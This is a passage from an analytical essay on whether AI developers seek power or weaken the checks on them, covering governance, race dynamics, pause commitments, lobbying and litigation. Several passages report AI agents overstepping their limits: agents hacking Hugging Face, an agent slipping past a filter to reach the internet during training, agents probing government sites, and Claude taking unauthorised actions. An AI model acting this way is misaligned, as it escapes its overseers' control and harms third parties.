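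OpenAI also wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", the political result that its critics fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026 that were more political in tone than the charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Statements like these are weak evidence about motive, because a company that wanted power would have good reason to publish them too.

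The start-up Mechanize is more direct, describing its purpose as "the full automation of the economy" (quoted in *Technocalvinism*, Drago's 2025 rebuttal of the company's views). In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize argued that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economics. It compared humanity to a "roaring stream" finding the easiest way into a valley rather than to a ship's captain. On this view, it makes little difference whether a start-up builds agents that take over whole jobs or tools that help people do them, because full automation will come either way.

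*Water Above the Ocean*, a sympathetic response by a self-described technodeterminist, pointed out that Mechanize argued at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but spent only a paragraph and a half on why a fully automated world would be good. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, was much harsher, calling the essay the kind of justification that smart people produce when they do evil things. He objected that the essay denies agency altogether, including the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Kulveit is the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, so his objection is further evidence that the paper's argument doesn't rest on determinism.

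Mechanize's position also has its own problem, because if the company can bring full automation forward, the timing isn't fixed and other people can push it back. A twenty-year delay would last half the working life of somebody who is now 25.

### The founders' messages

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders wanted comes from their private messages. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit, and its founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money they thought AGI would require. Elon Musk, who gave the non-profit $38 million in its first years, wanted to run the new company and own most of it.

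That September, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, emailed Musk and Altman about concerns he and another founder, Greg Brockman, shared. He told Musk that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. He reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of the rival company DeepMind might create. He also asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and how AGI related to his political goals. The talks broke down, and Musk left the board a few months later.

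The email became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning the non-profit into a moneymaking business behind his back. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that he wanted up to $150 billion for the non-profit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit company. The jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune had described the central question as whether the founders' early communications created a charitable trust that Altman and Brockman then violated. Because the suit failed on timing, the jury didn't decide that question.

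Sutskever's email is one participant's view of the others, written during a quarrel, so it can't establish what Musk or Altman wanted. But it shows that the founders expected AGI to give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that they were bargaining over who that would be. We have no comparable evidence for Block. The founders also feared Hassabis. Even if they sought power only to keep it from someone they considered worse, they were still seeking it, and each rival can reason the same way about the others.

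### Who can overrule the leaders

The founders' original safeguard was that a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. The board fired Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he was back within the week, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Almost all the staff had threatened to leave unless he returned, so the employees turned out to be a stronger check than the board, and they used that power to restore him.

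That strength came from OpenAI's need for its researchers, but AI developers may not always need them. The safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A developer with such models could ignore employees' threats to resign, so AI developers may be among the first companies where automation removes this check.

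*Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that OpenAI also limited how much its investors could earn. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but it abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed a compromise restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and OpenAI removed the limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. However, nearly all the foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, so they would mostly have been using this power over themselves.

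Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records smaller changes to who can object inside the company. In April 2026 the trust gained the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the board can change the policy itself after only consulting the trust. In July Anthropic stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These reasons are plausible, but the change also means fewer people can spot a problem.

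### An executive's warning about his own industry

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to write. These companies control data centres, have the best models and know most about using them. Some could also try to manipulate the many millions of people they reach every day. Amodei concluded that how AI companies govern themselves deserves close scrutiny.

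Unlike the large companies that Saeri and colleagues examined, Amodei acknowledges this danger, but knowing about it doesn't show that he wants the power. Quartz read the essay partly as a "positioning statement", since a warning from the head of a leading developer also advertises how powerful its products are.

Amodei also described a trap, in which AI promises so much money that people struggle to restrain it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI's arrival "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". By November he was instead stressing developers' choices, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Both statements could be true if AI is coming anyway but developers can still affect when it comes and how safe it is, which is the usual justification for building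 it.

### What a delay achieves

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if a cautious developer stopped, people would lose the benefits of AI or the technology would end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a version of the replacement argument, the claim that holding back changes nothing because a rival would do the same anyway.

Suppose the leading developer is about to build a dangerous system, and its closest rival would build one g weeks later. The leader now delays by d weeks. Let r be the share of the delay that passes on to the rival, which may slow down because it feels less pressure or has less of the leader's work to copy. The world gets the system from whoever finishes first, so it arrives later by

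min(d, g + r·d) weeks.

| Leader's delay (d) | Rival's lag (g) | Share passed on (r) | System arrives later by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 0 | 6 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 0 | 13 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 0.5 | 26 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 0 | 0.5 | 13 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the only one in which holding back achieves nothing, because the rival is level with the leader and its progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A developer with a lead can always gain some time by holding back, even if its rival ignores it completely. But restraint could backfire if customers, investors and researchers desert a developer that pauses, because the rival may then speed up, which would make r negative.

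The formula leaves out which developer gets there first, which matters if the rival is more careless. A cautious developer might then do harm by giving up its lead, even if doing so gained everyone a few weeks. But this argument depends on the developer being right that it is more careful than its competitors, which they would probably dispute.

Amodei has supplied rough figures for g. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So the American companies could gain up to a year by slowing down together, even if the Chinese companies did not slow down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many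 years, so he wants an international agreement as well. If he is right, the replacement argument is a weak reason to refuse a short delay but a real objection to a long delay by a single country.

### How a race can start from a false belief

Developers may also race because each wrongly expects the others to. Imagine two developers who would both prefer a slower pace. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the first one:

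| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| First developer races | 2 | 1 |

In the layoff trap, a firm did better by automating no matter what the others did. Here the first developer does better by doing the same as its rival, whether that is holding back or racing. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one half.

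Slowing down is harder with more rivals. Suppose a developer has three, and any one of them could spoil the result by racing. To be about 50% sure that all three will slow down, the developer must be about 79% sure of each, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5. Four developers who all want to slow down will therefore race if each is only 70% sure of each of the others. Afterwards, each can cite the race as proof that it was right not to trust the others.

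A promise to slow down doesn't easily solve the problem. In the table, the first developer always gains if its rival holds back, so it would call for restraint even if it planned to race. This is a reason for caution about the events of 12 September 2026, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down and, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

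On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the agreement, alleging an illegal pact to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some of the necessary conversations would require a government waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

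The consumers have a point, because companies that agree to hold back their products normally do so at their customers' expense. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown set by public authorities would avoid part of this problem and give each company better reason to believe that the others will comply.

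### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has acted on the argument that rivals would replace a developer that held back. From 2023 its scaling policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became too dangerous, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. The new policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if a careful developer paused and others didn't. But the policy also says that "this situation has not yet arisen". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

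Anthropic gave other reasons that would apply even if it had no rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. A company acting alone may also be unable to meet the strictest security standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision added that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

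The announcement also contains evidence against the competitive reason. Anthropic reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy, so r in the formula had been above zero. The company expected future safeguards to cost much more, and it may be right that rivals would copy only cheap ones. However, it withdrew the promise based on a forecast, before any rival had taken advantage of the promise.

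The policy now contains narrower promises for highly capable models. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race between developers who can't verify one another's safety, which is roughly how Amodei describes the industry. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But if every developer adopted the same policy, each might wait for proof of the others' safety before committing to anything.

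### What happened when developers slowed down

Developers did pause later that year, which gives a limited test of whether their rivals would take advantage. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

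Anthropic didn't use OpenAI's pause to rush ahead. About two weeks later, it announced a pause in some of its own training, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause as long as its safety rules were followed. Claude's unauthorised actions gave Anthropic its own reason to pause, so we can't credit OpenAI's example for the decision. Still, if Anthropic were convinced that any delay would let a rival overtake it, we would expect it to have been more reluctant.

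OpenAI stopped again the next month, after one of its agents found a gap in a filter and reached the public internet during training on 20 September. The company halted that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's rivals announced no matching halt, and President Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). So OpenAI accepted this delay without any assurance that they would wait.

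Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or worse break-ins, so they may have been in its own interest. Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain that way. In November, nine months after deciding that it couldn't promise to pause alone, Anthropic alone postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted better security and alignment first. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

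Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a different kind of sacrifice. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model was still good at hacking, and Moonshot didn't slow its general progress. But the choice counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will pursue every capability an American company holds back.

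These cases suggest that a leading developer can pause for weeks and stay in business. They don't show what would happen in a pause of a year or more, when customers might switch and researchers might leave.

### Contracts that make stopping harder

A developer can reduce its own freedom to stop by committing to future spending. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in such commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, its total revenue would take about thirteen years to match the commitments, or two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done.

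Such commitments make growth almost necessary. Anthropic may be able to spread the payments over many years, renegotiate them or resell computing power it doesn't need, so the total isn't due all at once. But a year without better models would be much more dangerous for a company with these contracts than for one without them, and its executives could truthfully say that they can't afford to stop.

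This shouldn't excuse them under the four-part test. A man who loses his rent money at a casino can't pay the rent, but he chose to gamble. Similarly, we should judge a developer's discretion partly by the choices it had when it signed the contracts. Anthropic could answer that a developer without enough computers would have fallen behind those that bought them. That makes the contracts more understandable, but competition doesn't determine how much a company must commit to in advance.

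### Whether to leave

The replacement argument also applies to individual employees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to quit. An employee might reply that someone less careful would take the job, just as developers say that less careful rivals would take their place.

Amodei makes a fuller case for staying in his second essay. He thinks Anthropic can reduce the danger from the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He would stop building AI if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely.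 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

If Amodei is right about recruitment, his evidence also supports Bengio, because companies that change their behaviour when candidates turn them down should also notice when their own staff quit. It is harder to tell whether an employee has more influence by leaving once or by staying to object many times. Staying is probably better if the employee's objections can stop a launch, but if the company can ignore those objections, leaving may be the only form of refusal it notices.

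### AI developers on the four-part test

The leading developers have discretion over their pace, at least for weeks or months at a time, and they have clearly gained power. They differ in whether they meet the other two conditions.

Mechanize aims for an economy that doesn't need workers, in which a strike would achieve nothing. Workers' loss of bargaining power is part of what full automation means, so it is hardly a side effect of the company's plan. But an aggrandizer enlarges its own power, and Mechanize could achieve its goal even if other companies gained nearly all the power, so it could do a great deal to disempower people without being an aggrandizer.

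Anthropic openly seeks influence over its competitors. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, which can pull others upward "with more force". He wants this influence as a means to safety, but the test also counts control sought as a means. It is harder to show that Anthropic has weakened a check. Its promise to pause was never a check in the relevant sense, because nobody outside the company could enforce it. The company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which gives outsiders more opportunity to catch its mistakes.

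OpenAI came closer to the Hungarian pattern when it proposed to free its business from its non-profit's control. It had a financial reason, since investors wanted a simpler structure and had made some of their money conditional on a change. But the plan would also have freed Altman from the only body with the authority to fire him, a year after that body had tried to do so. The attorneys general helped to stop the plan, so the non-profit kept that authority. On this evidence OpenAI doesn't meet the fourth condition, though the failed attempt can still be evidence of what the company was aiming at.

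## How AI companies act on the rules that restrain them

A company can oppose a rule without weakening a check on its power. Governments often appeal against judgments without being accused of attacking the courts, whereas Orbán's government changed who the judges were. Similarly, a developer that asks a court to strike down a ban on one product is opposing a rule, but one that asks Congress to stop the states from regulating AI is trying to take away their power to make rules, including future ones.

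### The campaign to override state laws

State legislatures in the United States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry complains that companies may have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which lets them be stricter.

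In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI suggested that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state rules. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July 2025.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a team that would contest such laws in court, and it withheld part of the federal funding for broadband from any state whose AI laws were "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to override state laws. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

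In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

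In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to what the industry wanted. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary under which the federal rules would be a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive and states would keep most of their power.

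The industry has had little success in court either. On 27 July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. xAI argued that the ban, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, restricts free speech. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

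xAI was fighting a rule, and it relied on a check to do so, since a judge decides the outcome. The same goes for CCIA's request that Connecticut's governor veto a broad AI law in May 2026, which he signed anyway. The moratorium was an attack on capacity, because it would have tied the states' hands for a decade whatever AI turned out to do. A ceiling is harder to classify. It takes power from the states, but if Congress writes demanding rules and pays for enforcement, companies could end up under a stronger check than before.

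### A check cut back before it existed

In May 2026 the White House drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days' access to advanced models before their release to other partners. Some people in the industry pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump cancelled a signing event that several companies had planned to attend. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed in June allows up to 30 days, and developers take part voluntarily.

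PPC Land attributes the delay partly to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. If those objections were decisive, the companies kept the government from gaining 60 days to find problems, but nobody lost a power they already had. An aggrandizer has to weaken an existing check; otherwise, every company that argued against a new regulation would be an aggrandizer.

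### Money in elections

AI developers spend far less on ordinary lobbying than their executives and investors have put into elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, but it also lobbies on behalf of its social networks.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Brockman's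 gift is his own, not OpenAI's, but a company's president is unlikely to spend millions on a policy his company opposes.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the network belongs to a new type of super PAC modelled on Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry built to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Punishing one legislator to frighten the rest is more serious than the ordinary politics of supporting candidates who share your views, because a legislature whose members are afraid to propose rules is less able to make them.

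Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

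The network was more cautious in November's general election, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake favours safe seats because small sums spent on likely winners reward loyalty and improve a super PAC's record. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

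*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs had together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto supplied about $170 million of the money, so this is mainly crypto's record. Republicans backed by either AI network mostly lost in the closest races, and Democrats won control of Congress, so the Republicans' poor results overall explain some of the defeats. Still, Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left and no obvious hold over Congress. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

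Bot Mutiny also cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Those rules let voters see who is behind the advertisements they watch, so if the allegation is right, the network was weakening a check on itself while it campaigned.

### Subpoenas to critics

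OpenAI's conduct towards some of its critics raised a similar concern in 2025. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

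Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. His explanation is at least partly reasonable, because Musk owns a competing developer, and a company he is suing would want to know if apparently independent critics were working for him.

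Donation records would have answered OpenAI's question about who funds its critics. The subpoenas also asked for messages to legislators about a safety law, which reveal much more about how the critics work than about who pays them. That request fits a wish to intimidate critics better than a wish to learn who funds them. But lawyers routinely ask for more than they need, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Hungarian retirement ages. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly objected to the subpoenas, which suggests that the company's staff didn't share a plan to silence anyone.

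Whatever OpenAI's motive, a group with a handful of employees has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and people may hesitate to write to the group if OpenAI's lawyers could read their messages. Even so, Encode kept criticising the company, and California adopted SB 53 in September 2025.

### Developers that ask for rules

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In June 2025 Amodei also argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI was more reserved about state rules, and asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with them if they had joined a similar federal or European arrangement.

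Anthropic and Amodei have both funded campaigning for more restraint on AI companies. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. It's hard to see why a company that wanted to be free of restraint would do this.

Anthropic might want restraints that suit it. It already published a safety policy, so SB 53 obliged its competitors to do something that required little more of Anthropic. A company that funds one side of a debate may also gain influence over what the eventual rules require. These are good reasons not to treat Anthropic as disinterested, but they don't make its support for SB 53 an attack on a check on its power, because the law gives California a power over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw if it changes its mind.

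### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it "a start", according to *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026).

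The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

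A company that can dismiss its auditor, or stop hiring one, can remove the check when it becomes inconvenient, and an AI auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. A developer can easily withdraw a promise, as Anthropic had already done when it dropped its commitment to pause. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but the law requires an audit, and regulators can punish an auditor who approves false figures. The accord has no equivalent requirement or penalty.

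Voluntary audits can still be useful. They give people practice at auditing AI developers, which would help if a later law required audits, and the accord mentions future laws or regulations. If an auditor resigned in protest, employees, journalists and legislators would want to know why. But a voluntary scheme can also make a law seem unnecessary. Sacks responded to the accord by saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

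### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A public promise can also become legally enforceable, and this may happen to OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people when it promised strict controls and constant oversight during testing. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

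OpenAI did not have to promise oversight, but now that it has, it may not be free to neglect it. The accord's signatories could likewise face claims if they advertise audits that don't happen. Unfortunately, this risk also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's inquiries. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, according to the complaint, refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, OpenAI was making a law harder to enforce, which is closer to aggrandizement than lobbying against the law would have been.

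These are one side's allegations, and companies are entitled to object to broad subpoenas, just as Encode was. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office, and points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. It thinks the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would matter far more. Bonta's office also helped to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its non-profit's control in 2025. California can still restrain the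 company if the state keeps the legal powers that the override campaign is trying to limit.

### Whether competition forces companies to lobby

Companies might say they have to lobby, because a developer that accepted every rule would lose to competitors that didn't. That argument is less convincing when a rule applies to all of them, as in the example where every bank must employ loan reviewers.

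Suppose an audit rule costs each AI developer it applies to $100 million a year. If it applies to only one of five competing developers, that developer can't raise its prices without losing customers, so it bears the whole cost. If it applies to all five, they can all raise their prices, and customers might end up paying $80 million of each developer's cost. Each developer then loses only $20 million and none falls behind the others, so a firm that worries only about its rivals has much less reason to fight the rule.

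The five developers still have some reason to fight the rule, because together they lose $100 million a year. If they shared the cost of a $50 million campaign to defeat it, the campaign would pay off within a year. But no single developer would fund it to save $20 million that year, and one that contributed nothing would benefit just as much from a victory. Competition therefore doesn't force any developer to join a campaign against a rule that binds them all, because one that holds back does best. In the layoff trap, by contrast, a firm that held back while the others automated did worse than they did.

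Financial interest could explain the large donations to Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz owns parts of many AI companies, so it gains whenever the whole industry saves money. Its founders could therefore expect a good return on $50 million without wanting control for its own sake.

Foreign competition also limits what we can infer. The White House's request for early access to models applies to American developers, so a delay of 90 days might help Chinese ones. That delay would use up between a quarter and half of the American lead, as Amodei estimates it, so Trump's reason for rejecting the longer period was at least relevant. Foreign competition is a weaker objection to most state laws, because they can also bind a Chinese company that sells its models in the state, though not one that sells only elsewhere.

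A rule that applies to every developer can also burden some much more than others. Minnesota's ban covers any company, but a developer whose image generator already refuses to undress people has nothing to change. xAI may have fought the ban because its own product could do this. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53, which placed little burden on it.

Competition between American developers doesn't easily explain the campaign to override state AI laws. A strict national law would replace fifty sets of rules with one and bind all developers equally, but Leading the Future wants the national rules to be light, and the moratorium offered none. A wish to save the whole industry money explains this well enough, but it doesn't rule out that the campaign's backers are aiming at control. A firm that automates to save on wages may reduce its workers' power only as a side effect, whereas donors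 who fund a campaign to stop states from regulating AI intend the states to lose power, because that is how they expect to save money.

The backers also had discretion, since none of them would have gone out of business if they had not spent the money. They have so far failed to become aggrandizers because the Senate voted the moratorium down and the states kept legislating. Congress could learn more about what the companies want by offering them a strict ceiling, meaning a federal law that requires audits and bars stricter state laws. Developers who mainly dislike the patchwork of state laws should accept that offer, so a developer who would accept only a lenient ceiling wants fewer restraints, not just uniform ones.

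## Governments that automate to gain control

The aggrandizer model may fit governments better than it fits most firms. A company that wants to be free of a regulator has to persuade a legislature or a court to weaken it, while a government can often do this itself, because it hires, pays and dismisses many of the people whose job is to restrain it. A government also has less excuse for replacing its staff. A call-centre contractor that doesn't automate may lose its customers to a cheaper rival, but a tax office has no competitors. Governments therefore usually have discretion about automating, and when they replace officials who could have refused an order, they weaken a check on their own power.

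### Orders that people can refuse

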